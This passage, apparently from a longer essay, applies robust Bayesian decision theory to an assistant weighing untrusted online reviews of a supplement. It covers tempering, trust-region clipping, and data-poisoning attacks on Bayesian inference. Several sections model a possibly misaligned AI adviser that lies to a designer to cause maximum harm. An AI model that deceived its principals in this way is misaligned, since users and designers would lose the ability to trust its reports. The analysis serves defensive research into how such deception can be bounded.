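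The version based on losses also tends to focus on states in which every action does badly, a weakness of maxmin that *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) describes.

### Learning less from doubtful evidence

Another approach is to reduce how much the assistant learns from evidence it doesn't fully trust. A *tempered* posterior raises the likelihood to a power ζ between 0 and 1:

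posterior ∝ prior × likelihood<sup>ζ</sup>

This is Bayes' rule when ζ = 1, and the evidence has no effect when ζ = 0. At ζ = 0.5, one "safe" review lowers the probability of harm from 20% to 7.7%, but the assistant should still refer the user. Recommending is best only when ζ is above about 0.82.

A fixed power offers little protection against large numbers of fake reviews. At ζ = 0.5, a hundred planted reviews still count as fifty honest ones. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, therefore make the power shrink as data accumulate. They assume that the observed data are a slightly distorted copy of data that would fit the model. Instead of updating on the exact observations, they update on the fact that the undistorted data lie somewhere nearby. The result, a *coarsened* posterior, is approximately a tempered one with

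ζ = 1 / (1 + *n*/α)

Here *n* is the number of observations, and α is larger when the analyst expects less distortion. The *n* observations count as only *n*ζ, which is always less than α.

Their simplest example amounts to testing whether a coin is fair. They set α to 1,250 to tolerate an error of about 0.02 in the proportion of heads, and simulated a coin that came up heads 51% of the time. With enough tosses, the ordinary posterior rejected fairness, while the coarsened posterior continued to favour it. When the coin came up heads 56% of the time, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened posterior also moved towards rejecting fairness.

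α limits how much evidence reviews can supply together. If α is 1, any number of reviews counts for less than one honest review. The assistant would need five "safe" reviews to recommend the supplement, and the probability of harm would never fall below 2.7%. If α is below about 0.82, it would never recommend the supplement on reviews alone.

Coarsening works better for small distortions than for fabrication. If one seller wrote every review, the true probability of harm remains 20%, but the coarsened estimate keeps falling as reviews accumulate. The earlier model that allows for a single author does better. Tempering also discounts bad news that the assistant should trust. A seller would never plant a "harmful" verdict, but at ζ = 0.5 such a verdict raises the probability of harm only to 43%, which leads to referral.

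Miller and Dunson write that analysts should model how the data became corrupted if they can easily do so. A seller who always says "safe" is easy to model. Tempering is more useful for sources that are unreliable in ways the assistant can't describe.

Watson and Holmes show that worst-case reasoning can also lead to tempering. They imagine an opponent who can shift probability towards the states where an action does badly, but only within a limited distance of the original model. The most damaging shift multiplies each state's probability by e<sup>λ × loss</sup>, where λ increases with the permitted distance, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the action is a forecast, scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the robust choice is a tempered forecast.

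A fictional decision about funding a vaccine illustrates why hostile and random errors need separate tests. The original model slightly favoured keeping the existing treatment, but a very small hostile change to the model made the vaccine the better choice. Random changes, even large ones, never made the vaccine more likely than the existing treatment to be the better choice. A check using random errors could therefore make advice based on planted evidence look safer than it is.

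### Choosing what to find out next

In *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Harikumar, Katt and colleagues, 2026), the worst case also guides which data to collect. One example is a doctor who must choose a treatment for a new patient and can first request earlier patients' outcomes. Some measurement, such as cholesterol, could differ from its recorded value by up to ε, which here is a distance rather than a probability. The method finds each treatment's worst outcome within that distance and favours the treatment whose worst outcome is best. It then requests the record that should most reduce uncertainty about which treatment that is.

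The researchers prove that the outcome this protection guarantees can't be better than the best outcome at the recorded value, and that it can't improve as ε grows.

In one simulation, each method started with 100 cases and could request outcomes from another 299. The researchers tested each method's choices among three actions on 500 new cases, using 5,000 perturbed samples. The robust method had a better average, a better worst case and a better average over the worst tenth of outcomes than five other ways of choosing data, both when ε was 0.3 and when it was 0.5.

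Without perturbations, a similar method that ignored the worst case was more accurate and assigned higher confidence to its choices. But its decisions changed more often as new data arrived, and its results became much worse under perturbation. High confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether a decision would withstand new data or perturbation.

The researchers also used real data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of joint disease, to choose among five follow-up times for patients. The robust method matched or beat the alternatives when ε was 0.7, but performed worse when ε was 20, because the worst case was unrealistically severe. In the simulation, small values of ε worked best against small perturbations and medium values against larger ones.

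Harikumar and colleagues assume that an expert can say which measurement might change and by how much. Their tests alter numbers within those limits, and such changes are much easier to defend against than entire reviews invented by a seller. The idea of choosing evidence by its effect on the decision still applies. Once the assistant has several similar "safe" reviews, finding out who wrote them is probably more useful than finding another.

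### Is the size of the neighbourhood arbitrary?

Critics can object that choosing ε is no easier than choosing a prior. Suppose the assistant refers the user whenever referral is best somewhere in the range. It then recommends the supplement if the source's contamination is assumed to be at most 4%, but refers the user if the assumed limit is 5%. Few people could defend one figure over the other.

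Choosing how much distance to allow is no easier with other measures. Watson and Holmes use Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and call the choice of its size an open problem. In the supplement case, a divergence of 0.0028 from the original posterior is enough to make referral better than recommending, but it is hard to say whether that is a large or a small error.

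Including every possible model doesn't solve the problem. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi and Scovel (2015) studied problems with a continuous range of possibilities, in which the analyst specifies only a limited number of features of the prior. Under general conditions, the bounds on the posterior become as wide as possible, however much data the analyst has. The priors that produce these bounds make the observed data extremely improbable. Ruling out such priors makes the answer more robust but limits what the analyst can learn. In reply to a comment, Owhadi and Scovel agreed that dividing the possibilities into coarse enough categories would restore robustness. The supplement case has only two states, so its bounds stay narrow when ε is small.

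Data can sometimes determine the size of the set. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) keeps the models that explain the data nearly as well as the best one. Suppose investigators check a site's reviews and find them all honest. An assistant could then keep every value of *h* that makes this record at least 15% as probable as *h* = 1 does. If the only danger is a seller who says "safe", 33 honest reviews would leave only values high enough to justify a recommendation. The 15% cutoff is still a choice, and an unfamiliar site has no such record.

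A more practical approach is to report how the answer changes with ε. *A Bayesian computer model analysis of Robust Bayesian analyses* (2017) contaminates a likelihood by amounts from 0 to 1 and reports the results across that range, so experts can look up the values they find plausible. For advice, the most useful result is the *flip point*, the smallest contamination that could change the best action.

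| What may be wrong | Flips to referral at | Without referral, flips to advising against at |
|---|---|---|
| The prior | 9% | 34% |
| The source, if liars always say "safe" | 5.7% | 30% |
| The source, however liars behave | 4.8% | 21% |
| Both the prior and the source, by the same amount | 2.9% | 11% |
| The source, if sellers plant reviews only for harmful supplements | 1.1% | 5.8% |

An assistant could tell the user that the only review it found calls the supplement safe, but that the review justifies taking the supplement only if the chance that the review is fake is below about one in twenty. This is more useful than a general warning that online information may be unreliable, because a user who knows the reviewer can act on the advice, and one who has never heard of the site has a clear reason to ask a pharmacist.

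The flip point still depends on the kind of error the analyst considers. In the last row, the advice changes if a little over 1% of reviews are fake, so a flip point of 4.8% would be falsely reassuring if sellers of harmful products wrote most of the fakes. The assistant therefore has to report what kind of dishonesty the figure covers. It also needs to estimate the rate of that dishonesty, but only well enough to tell whether it is above or below the flip point.

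Researchers can also measure a flip point by counting how many pieces of evidence must be deleted or repeated to change the decision. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) showed that an attacker can steer a Bayesian's beliefs by deleting or repeating true observations. In an example from *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026), deleting 7 of 919 homes from a dataset reversed the best action, even though the attacker could not delete any homes in the county the decision concerned. The same method can measure how easily a decision changes when data are missing.

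For supplement reviews, the corresponding question is how many bad reviews someone would have had to hide to make the recommendation wrong. If all the reviews are honest and independent, it takes one hidden "harmful" review when the recommendation is based on a single "safe" review, and three when it is based on three. Hiding three would be easy on the seller's own website, but much harder on a site where the seller can't delete reviews.

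## How much should very confident advice from an untrusted source count?

Robust Bayesian analysis can show that a recommendation depends on whether a source is honest, but it needs an extra rule to choose an action. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) derive such a rule, under which the assistant takes moderate reports at face value and tones down extreme ones. If an untrusted source claims to be almost certain, the assistant acts as if the source were only fairly confident.

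In Dworczak and Smolin's paper, a person gets advice from an AI that may have the wrong aims. They say their model covers any source that people don't fully trust, such as messages between allies that an enemy could intercept and change. The same mathematics applies when an assistant doubts a web page, with the assistant in the person's place and the page in the AI's.

### An adviser who may do as much damage as possible

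With probability *h*, the adviser truthfully reports how likely it thinks each state is. Otherwise it can report anything. The assistant chooses in advance how to respond to every possible report, and it judges each such rule by its guaranteed loss:

guaranteed loss = *h* × (expected loss if the adviser is honest) + (1 − *h*) × (largest expected loss a dishonest adviser could cause)

The best rule has the smallest worst-case loss. Its formula resembles the Hurwicz rule, but its weight is the probability that the source is honest, whereas the Hurwicz weight describes an attitude to ambiguity. The rule guards against the worst case because the assistant can't exclude any kind of dishonest report. Dworczak and Smolin stress that this doesn't imply the adviser is actually malicious.

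Their main theorem is that every optimal rule is equivalent to one with a trust region, a set of reported beliefs that the assistant takes at face value. The assistant treats any report outside the region as if it were on the region's edge. For a yes-or-no question, the region is an interval around the prior, so the rule clips reports above or below the interval to the nearest endpoint.

A liar will try to provoke the most damaging response the assistant is willing to give. The possible damage therefore depends on the set of responses the assistant might give, not on which report leads to which response. Once the assistant has settled on that set, it should answer each report with whichever response in the set would be best if the report were true. Moderate reports then get their ideal response, but an extreme report gets only the closest one available because its ideal response is outside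 the set. A larger set lets the assistant make better use of honest advice but also lets a liar do more damage.

The assistant combines the clipped belief with its own evidence by Bayes' rule. It never gains by distorting its own evidence to compensate for an untrusted adviser.

Dworczak and Smolin apply the idea to an AI that estimates the probability that a scan shows cancer. Doctors would use its intermediate estimates as reported and replace very high or very low ones with the nearest edge of the trusted range. They would need other evidence, such as further tests or a second reader, to reach a conclusion close to certainty.

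### A worked example

Suppose the assistant has to state the probability that a claim is true. Its loss is the squared difference between that probability and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). The prior is 1/2, and an honest source is equally likely to report any probability between 0 and 1.

The problem is symmetric, so a trust region with lower edge *l* has upper edge 1 − *l*. A liar who thinks the claim is probably true does the most damage with a report below *l*, and one who thinks it is probably false does so with a report above 1 − *l*.

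The lower edge has to equal the average probability of truth behind all the reports that fall below it. Honest reports below *l* are a share *hl* of all reports, with an average of *l*/2. Dishonest ones are a share (1 − *h*)/2. They concern claims whose probability of truth is between 1/2 and 1, or 3/4 on average. This gives

*l* = [*hl* × *l*/2 + (1 − *h*)/2 × 3/4] / [*hl* + (1 − *h*)/2]

which rearranges to

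4*hl*² + 4(1 − *h*)*l* − 3(1 − *h*) = 0

The table shows the resulting intervals and compares the guaranteed loss of clipping with that of believing every report. Ignoring the source always gives a loss of 0.250.

| *h* | Trusted interval | Loss with clipping | Loss if the assistant believes every report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.247 | 0.400 |
| 0.75 | 0.36–0.64 | 0.233 | 0.313 |
| 0.9 | 0.24–0.76 | 0.203 | 0.225 |
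| 0.99 | 0.08–0.92 | 0.172 | 0.173 |

Believing every report is better than ignoring the source only when *h* is above 0.86, but clipping the reports is better than ignoring the source whenever *h* is above 0.5. At *h* = 0.9, clipping changes almost half of all honest reports. Even so, compared with believing every report, it raises the loss from an honest source only from 0.167 to 0.176, and it cuts the loss from a dishonest source from 0.750 to 0.449.

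The interval widens slowly as *h* approaches 1. To halve the lower edge, the chance of dishonesty has to fall to about a quarter of its previous value. The assistant would take a report of 4% at face value only if the source were honest at least about 99.8% of the time.

The interval also depends on the decision, and moves away from the end where small changes in belief matter most. If small probabilities of harm matter most, the assistant should trust slightly more of the alarming reports and slightly fewer of the reassuring ones. For example, if sensitivity falls steadily from its highest value at 0 to zero at 1, the interval for *h* = 0.9 moves only from 0.238–0.762 to 0.242–0.766.

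### Why a Bayesian would clip too

One objection to the maxmin rule was that it judges different actions under different assumptions about the source. The trust-region rule avoids this. Dworczak and Smolin prove that, if the possible reports and the assistant's possible private information are finite in number, an optimal rule is the ordinary Bayesian response to a single lying strategy, which is also the strategy that damages the rule most. The rule and the strategy form an equilibrium, meaning that neither the assistant nor the source could do better by changing its behaviour.

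In the worked example with *h* = 0.9, one such liar sends the most extreme reports most often:

| Reported probability | Share of these reports that are lies | Bayesian probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 21% | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 7% | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0.30 |

A report of 0 would be stronger evidence than a report of 0.2 if both were honest, but it is also more likely to be a lie. The two effects cancel, so a Bayesian who knew the liar's strategy would treat both reports as 0.24.

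This liar adapts to the assistant's rule, unlike the fixed dishonest process in Noor and Yang's account. The equilibrium shows what a Bayesian should believe once the liar has fully adapted.

This result means the assistant has no reason to abandon the rule after seeing a report, because the rule is already the best response to that report given this liar. An auditor can also use the result to prove that a proposed rule is optimal, by finding a liar who does the most damage to that rule and against whom no other rule does better. This is often easier than comparing the rule with every alternative.

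### Trust in the supplement case

A reviewer can call the supplement only "safe" or "harmful". The most damaging liar gives the opposite of an honest reviewer's verdict. The next table shows the probability of harm that a Bayesian facing this liar would infer from each verdict. "Follow" means recommending the supplement after a "safe" review and advising against it after a "harmful" one.

| *h* | Harm after "safe" | Harm after "harmful" | Without referral | With referral |
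|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 69% | Follow | Follow |
| 0.95 | 3.9% | 61% | Follow | Follow |
| 0.9 | 5.2% | 53% | Follow | Refer |
| 0.75 | 9.7% | 37% | Advise against | Refer |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% | Advise against | Refer |

The probability that the reviewer is honest can be far lower here than the 99.8% needed in the previous example. An honest reviewer says "safe" 74% of the time, so honest "safe" verdicts greatly outnumber false ones, whereas honest reports close to 0 were rare in the previous example.

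With only two actions and no other information, trust is all or nothing. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the assistant should either follow every report or ignore them all, apart from borderline cases. In the supplement case without referral, following an honest reviewer leads to an average loss of 0.28. Following a liar who reverses every verdict leads to 2.52. Ignoring the review and advising against the supplement leads to 0.8. Following is therefore better when

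*h* × 0.28 + (1 − *h*) × 2.52 < 0.8

or when *h* is above 1.72/2.24, about 0.77. The threshold was 0.70 for a seller who always says "safe". Such a seller does less damage, because its verdict is sometimes correct.

Referral almost removes the difference between the thresholds for recommending the supplement, which are then 0.946 against the hostile liar and 0.943 against the seller. Preparing for the worst kind of liar requires only slightly more caution here, because the chance of being wrong about a harmful supplement is already the main factor in the decision.

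Dworczak and Smolin's liar knows only what an honest reviewer would have found, and that finding is wrong one time in ten. The liar in the most pessimistic robust Bayesian calculation knows whether the supplement is harmful, so the threshold in that calculation is slightly higher, at 0.952.

### How honest must a source be to help at all?

For a yes-or-no question, a source that is honest less than half the time can't guarantee any benefit. Suppose *h* is 0.2 and the two answers are equally likely. If a liar tells the truth three times in eight, the source is right exactly half the time and its answers carry no information. A liar who always gave the wrong answer would be less effective, because the assistant could believe the opposite.

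The liar's task is harder when there are many possible answers. Suppose a user reacts to a supplement with ten ingredients, each equally likely to be the cause, and a source names one. If *h* is 0.2, the source is right at least 20% of the time, because the liar can't remove the correct answers in the honest reports. A random guess would be right 10% of the time, so the named ingredient is a sensible one to test first, even though the source is usually dishonest.

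Dworczak and Smolin call the lowest useful value of *h* the "minimal viable alignment". With *N* possible states, it lies between 1/*N* and 1/2, depending on what the adviser knows. It equals 1/*N* when an honest adviser's reports can distinguish all the states.

This minimum applies when every small improvement in belief is useful, such as when choosing the order in which to test ingredients. Many decisions are coarser. If the assistant has only two actions and no information of its own, *h* must be at least 1/2 however many states there are, and may need to be much higher, as in the supplement case, where the threshold is 0.77.

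### Limiting what a doubtful adviser can affect

Clipping limits how far a report can move one decision. A designer can also limit what the adviser knows or how many decisions it influences. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) ask which facts about patients a designer should reveal to an AI that may be helpful or hostile. The designer knows what share of patients would benefit from a treatment, but not how those facts relate to that benefit. Each treatment scores +1 if the patient benefits and −1 otherwise.

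Suppose 40% of patients would benefit, and the designer reveals a fact that divides all patients into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who would benefit. If a helpful AI says so, the designer treats that group and the average gain is 0.4. A hostile AI could claim instead that nobody in the smaller group would benefit and that two thirds of the larger group would. This matches the known total of 40%, so the designer can't detect the lie. The designer then treats the larger group, none of whom benefit, and the average loss is 0.6.

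Fudenberg and Liang find that the designer should reveal facts that single out small groups. If 25% of patients would benefit from treatment and the fact separates 1% of patients from the other 99%, a hostile AI can cause at most 1% of patients to receive the wrong treatment. It can't claim that most of the other 99% would benefit, because the designer knows the true total. A designer who has no other control and gives the worst case more weight than the best case should reveal nothing.

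That last conclusion changes if the designer can also limit how much the facts could reveal about who would benefit or be harmed. When 25% of patients would benefit, revealing something is then worthwhile as long as the worst case gets less than two thirds of the weight. In a revised version of the paper, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) add a quota that fixes how many patients the AI selects. In one example, 4/9 of patients would benefit, and the designer gives the best case a weight of 3/8, which plays the role of *h*. With unrestricted information, relying on the AI never beats treating nobody. The designer then allows the AI to select only one patient in six, using information that can prove that a patient would benefit but never puts anyone's chance of benefiting below 1/3. A helpful AI gains 1/6 and a hostile one loses only 1/18, for a weighted gain of 1/36.

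The designer gains from using the AI in this example even though it is more likely to be hostile than helpful, mainly because of the quota. With the quota, *h* has to be above 1/4 for the AI to be worth using. If the AI had the same information but no quota, a hostile AI could select all the patients whose chance of benefit is 1/3, and *h* would have to be above 5/8.

The designer should also rely most on the AI for groups where the right decision is least clear. Fudenberg and Liang consider three age groups in which 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10 of patients would benefit. As the weight on the worst case rises, the designer stops relying on the AI first for the 1/10 group, then for the 7/10 group, and last for the 4/9 group, which is closest to an even split.

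An assistant can't control what the author of a web page knows, so limits on information don't carry over directly, but a quota might. Developers could cap the share of supplements for which any one website can change the assistant's answer from a referral to a recommendation. A dishonest site would then have to choose which products to promote. The cap would also block some honest recommendations, and it would work only across many similar questions, not for one user asking one question.

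Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when a person should hand a decision to an agent whose aims differ from their own. They prove that handing over every possible decision requires almost perfect agreement, meaning that the person would come to share the agent's preferences after learning what it believes and values. Handing over particular kinds of decision can make sense with much less agreement if the agent is better informed or has better options.

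In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it closed and get nothing. Opening it earns her 2 on average. Bob has seen one of the values that is not in the box. If he shared Alice's aims, letting him decide would earn her 2.33 on average. But half the time Bob values whatever is in the box at 4 more than Alice does, and the other half at 3 less, so he sometimes opens it when she would be better off leaving it closed, and sometimes leaves it closed when she would be better off opening it. Letting him decide then earns Alice 1.92 on average, slightly less than the 2 she would earn by deciding for herself.

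In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, but Alice can use only three boxes and Bob can use five. Bob earns 1.90 on average and Alice 0.67, so she could pay him a fee of up to 1.23 and still benefit. Herrmann and colleagues call this advantage *reach*. A forum that discusses compounds no medical site covers has reach. But other sources are also least likely to contradict planted evidence on those topics, so the assistant may have to accept a lower *h* in exchange for wider coverage.

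### Testing the assumptions

Dworczak and Smolin assume that the assistant knows *h*. If it knows only a range, it can use the lowest value, because lowering *h* never reduces a rule's guaranteed loss. In the worked example, moderate errors in *h* raise the guaranteed loss only slightly. If *h* is 0.9 but the assistant uses the narrower interval for 0.75, the loss is 0.212 instead of 0.203. If *h* is 0.75 but it uses the interval for 0.9, the loss is 0.244 instead of 0.233, which is still better than ignoring the source. All-or-nothing advice is more sensitive to errors, because a small one near the threshold reverses the advice, although the two choices have almost the same expected loss there.

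The assistant also has to know how accurate honest reports are and how often they are extreme, but it may not know either for an unfamiliar site.

A second assumption is that there is only one adviser. Guo and Kong (2024) study a group of equally accurate experts in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*. Each expert gives one of two verdicts, but up to *k* of them are hostile, know the truth, see the other verdicts and can work together. If the loss is the absolute gap between the forecast and the truth, the best rule discards the *k* highest and *k* lowest verdicts and averages the rest. Suppose an assistant has ten reviewers, at most two of them hostile, and three give a "harmful" verdict. The assistant would discard two verdicts of each kind, leaving one "harmful" verdict out of six and a forecast of 1/6. If only one or two reviewers said "harmful", the forecast would be 0.

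Like clipping, this method limits how far a few sources can move the result. It is optimal only if the hostile share is below a threshold that depends on the prior and the experts' accuracy. It can't work if half the reports may be hostile, since nothing would remain to average. If a seller could have written every review of an obscure supplement, the possible hostile share is well above half. Guo and Kong also show that a small group of adversaries can do serious damage when experts can give more varied reports or differ more in what they know.

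The third assumption is that the assistant makes a single decision. A source that expects many questions can answer the unimportant ones honestly and lie when lying benefits it most. Its *h* would then depend on the stakes, and a good record would be little evidence about its next answer. Herrmann and colleagues suggest treating repeated delegation as a learning problem, in which a person tries an agent and keeps using it if the results are good. They add that this helps less as the stakes rise. For example, an assistant shouldn't test a site's honesty by recommending supplements that may be harmful.

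Most sellers want sales and have no wish to hurt users, so it is unrealistic to assume they are purely hostile. If people might lie in both directions, it makes sense to clip alarming reports as well as reassuring ones. Dworczak and Smolin point to a model by Alonso and Padró i Miquel (2025) in which two interested parties try to push public opinion in opposite directions. In equilibrium, citizens accept moderate messages and clip extreme ones at both ends. A supplement's seller and a competitor could produce the same pattern.

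If only the seller might lie, the assistant needs to clip only reassuring reports. Suppose the claim in the worked example is that a product is harmful, and the liar always wants the lowest possible estimate. At *h* = 0.9, the lower edge is then 0.240, almost the same as the 0.238 for a purely hostile liar, but there is no upper edge. Assuming a hostile liar instead therefore barely changes how the assistant treats reassuring reports, but it makes the assistant discount warnings it should believe. In the supplement case at *h* = 0.9, that assumption leads the assistant to make a referral after a "harmful" review, but if only sellers lie, the review is honest and the assistant should advise against the supplement.

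## Can a cautious rule be exploited too?

Caution protects users from a seller who wants a recommendation, but it can also be exploited. A company can hurt a competitor with a single web page that makes the competitor's product look doubtful. Economists have also argued that a bookmaker can take money from anyone who follows an ambiguity-averse rule, though this requires several trades. Expected-utility reasoning is less vulnerable to both kinds of exploitation, but it has other weaknesses.

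### The bookmaker's trade

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that avoiding ambiguity looks reasonable in a single choice but leads to absurd results over a series of choices. Their examples use a version of Ellsberg's second urn, which held 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones. If each bet has a $10 prize, a bookmaker can exploit a customer who follows the maxmin rule:

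1. The customer holds a bet on "red or yellow", which is worth $3.33 at worst. A bet on "black or yellow" is worth $6.67, so the customer pays ten cents to swap.
2. The bookmaker draws a ball and says whether it is yellow. If it is, both bets win, and the customer has wasted ten cents.
3. If it isn't yellow, the customer's bet can win only on black, which may have no chance at all. Red has at least a one-in-three chance, so the customer swaps back.

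The customer ends up with the original bet and ten cents less, whatever the colour of the ball. Economists call such choices *dynamically inconsistent*, because the plan that looked best at the start no longer looks best once the customer gets news they knew might come. The bookmaker in Noor and Yang's argument exploits the same kind of reversal.

The trick works only on a customer who doesn't anticipate their own later choice, which even defenders of ambiguity aversion call irrational. A customer who looks ahead can refuse the first swap. The exploiter must also be able to trade, release information and trade again. That is possible with a shopping agent that can buy, exchange and return goods, but not with a chatbot answering a question about a supplement. The shopping agent's developers could make it add up the cost of a whole series of exchanges before agreeing to the first.

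### Refusing to read a free page

A maxmin customer who looks ahead may avoid information. Suppose the customer can either bet on "black or yellow" now or choose between the two bets after hearing whether the ball is yellow. The customer would switch to red after hearing the news, so choosing later is worth only $3.33 from today's point of view. The customer would pay up to $3.33 not to hear it.

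The same thing can happen in the supplement case if the assistant can't refer the user. Suppose *h* is between 0.68 and 1. Before the assistant reads the review, a plan to advise against the supplement regardless of what the review says has an expected loss of 0.80 for every *h*. A plan to follow the review has an expected loss of up to 0.83, so the best plan is to ignore it. But once the review says "safe", the assistant would recommend the supplement, because recommending it has a worst-case loss of 0.94 and advising against it has a worst-case loss of 0.97. If the assistant foresaw this, it would prefer not to open the page, even though reading it adds no loss in itself.

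The reversal happens because, after a "safe" verdict, advising against does worst when the source is fully honest. Before the verdict, that possibility did no harm, because an honest source is also more likely to say "harmful", and advising against works well in that case. The "safe" verdict rules that case out.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the customer who refuses to listen is giving up information to keep control over a later choice, not showing a dislike of information. Someone who could commit to a plan would never be worse off for learning more, because they could always plan to ignore the news. Siniscalchi sees a trade-off that a reasonable person could settle either way, and says that critics who find it embarrassing are expressing their own taste.

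That defence is weaker for an assistant than for a person. A person may have decided, after careful thought, to keep their attitude to ambiguity, but developers choose an assistant's rule for its users and can change it.

In the supplement case, the problem is small. It arises only when the lowest plausible *h* is between about 0.66 and 0.70, and it raises the worst-case loss by at most 0.06. Allowing referral removes the problem because the best plan and the best later choice both switch from referral to recommending when the lowest *h* passes 0.943, so the assistant has no reason to avoid the page.

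### Keeping to a plan

Committing to a plan in advance also defeats the bookmaker, but it can make later choices depend on things that no longer matter. Al-Najjar and Weinstein illustrate this with a sunk cost. Suppose the customer can buy an extra $10 prize that pays out if the ball is yellow, and will then bet on red or black after hearing that it isn't yellow.

If the extra prize costs $3, the customer buys it, because buying it and planning to bet on black is worth at least $3.67, while betting on red without it is worth $3.33. If the prize costs $4, the customer doesn't buy it and plans to bet on red. When the ball isn't yellow, the prize is worthless and the customer faces the same two bets either way. Yet a customer who keeps to the plan bets on black after buying the prize for $3 and on red after declining it at $4.

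Siniscalchi points out that the money affects the later choice only by settling which plan the customer starts with, and that the plans differ because of what a yellow ball would have paid. But he objects to a method by Hanany and Klibanoff, which keeps the plan optimal by discarding any probability distributions that would overturn it. Under this method, two people with identical information could disagree about how ambiguous it is because of prizes that neither can still win. An assistant that used it could give two users different ranges for the probability that the same review is honest.

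Epstein and Schneider's *recursive* model avoids reversals by working backwards from the last decision and using the worst case at each step. It requires a *rectangular* set of distributions, which means the set must contain every combination of one member's probabilities for the news with another member's probabilities after the news.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that the urn fails this test when the news is whether the ball is yellow. One distribution gives "not yellow" a probability of 1/3, and another gives red a probability of 1/3 if the ball is not yellow. Combining them gives red a probability of 1/9, although everyone knows a third of the balls are red.

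The same problem arises in the supplement case. With *h* between 0.68 and 1, a rectangular set would include prior probabilities of harm from 14% to 25%, although the assistant started with exactly 20%. The recursive model would then make the plan match the later choice, but only by adding probabilities that the assistant has no reason to believe.

Developers can commit an assistant to a plan more easily than people can commit themselves, but the plan that is best in advance may be hard to defend once the evidence arrives. Lim and Park (2026) discuss an example in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*. An old treatment worked for 55% of the 1,000 patients who received it, and a new one worked for 99% of 100 patients, but a standard minimax-regret rule still chooses the old treatment.

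The rule counts each success of the new treatment and each failure of the old one as a point for the new treatment. That gives 99 + 450 = 549 points out of 1,100, just under half. The rule's worst-case average performance is good when judged before anyone knows how many patients will get each treatment. To justify its choice after seeing the results, a Bayesian would have to be certain that the true difference between the treatments was about 2 percentage points, even though the observed difference was 44.

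Lim and Park also apply the rule to a real experiment on whether correcting Saudi men's beliefs about social norms led them to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. In 18 overlapping subgroups, the rule called for withholding the information, although a conventional test at the 10% level favoured providing it.

Their remedy is to choose the plan by anticipating the decisions the person will later want to make. For each possible set of data, they find the worst case over the beliefs the person would then hold, and they average these worst cases using one probability distribution over the data. The plan and the later choice then always agree. For an assistant free to respond to each review as it likes, this amounts to applying its cautious rule after reading the review. The remedy removes the inconsistency, but the assistant still has to decide which values of *h* are plausible.

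### Two bets in a row

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational agent never has a range of probabilities. He imagines offering someone two bets on whether it will rain, one immediately after the other:

| Bet | If it rains | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5. The person knows that both offers are coming and learns nothing about the weather in between. If their probability of rain ranges from 10% to 80%, the worst expected result is −$5 for bet A and −$7.50 for bet B. Someone who applies the maxmin rule to each bet separately rejects both and misses the guaranteed $5.

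One reply is that someone who rejects bet A should plan to accept bet B. Elga answers that a person who cares only about money has no reason to keep such a plan, because bet B has the same consequences whether or not they turned down bet A. He also rejects the idea that turning down A should narrow the person's range, because declining a bet is not evidence about the weather.

A better reply than either of these is to look ahead. Someone who has accepted A will also want B, because it turns a risky position into a certain $5. A maxmin reasoner who foresees this will accept A, so Elga's bets are a problem only for people who judge each offer in isolation. *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (Sud 2013) also defends a rule that gives the right answer here, but constructs a more elaborate series of choices that poses a harder problem. *Should subjective probabilities be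 sharp?* (Bradley and Steele 2014) argues against Elga that people with ranges of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

Like the bookmaker's argument, Elga's depends on the same decision-maker receiving linked offers. It is a good reason to make a trading agent consider its holdings as a whole, but it has little bearing on a single answer to a single user.

### When any verdict makes things less certain

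Evidence can also widen a range of probabilities whichever result is observed, an effect statisticians call *dilation*. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision.

Suppose a better-known supplement has a 3% prior probability of harm. Recommending it has an expected loss of 0.30, compared with 0.40 for referral. The assistant then finds a review from a source it has no information about. The reviewer might be honest or might state the opposite of what an honest reviewer would say. If *h* could be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of harm is between 0.3% and 22% whether the verdict is "safe" or "harmful".

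A maxmin assistant now refers the user, or advises against the supplement if it can't refer. The review contains no usable information, yet it has overturned a good recommendation, and it would have done so with either verdict. An expected-utility assistant that takes the average *h* to be 0.5 keeps its estimate at 3% and still recommends the supplement.

Dilation depends on how the assistant updates its beliefs. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) compares several rules for updating a set of distributions and finds that some cause the opposite fault, *contraction*, where the range narrows whatever the evidence turns out to be. A better model of the source helps more here than a different updating rule. If the only possible liar is a seller who always says "safe", a "safe" verdict gives a range of 0.3% to 3%, and recommending is still the best choice.

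### Planting doubt

A competitor can exploit this sensitivity deliberately. For the original supplement, with a 20% prior probability of harm, one "safe" review and no option of referral, the table shows what happens when the lowest plausible *h* falls from 0.67 to 0.66. The expected-utility rule treats every value in the range as equally likely.

| Rule and action | Loss if *h* is from 0.67 to 1 | Loss if *h* is from 0.66 to 1 |
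|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, recommend | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Maxmin, advise against | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Expected utility, recommend | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Expected utility, advise against | 0.94 | 0.94 |

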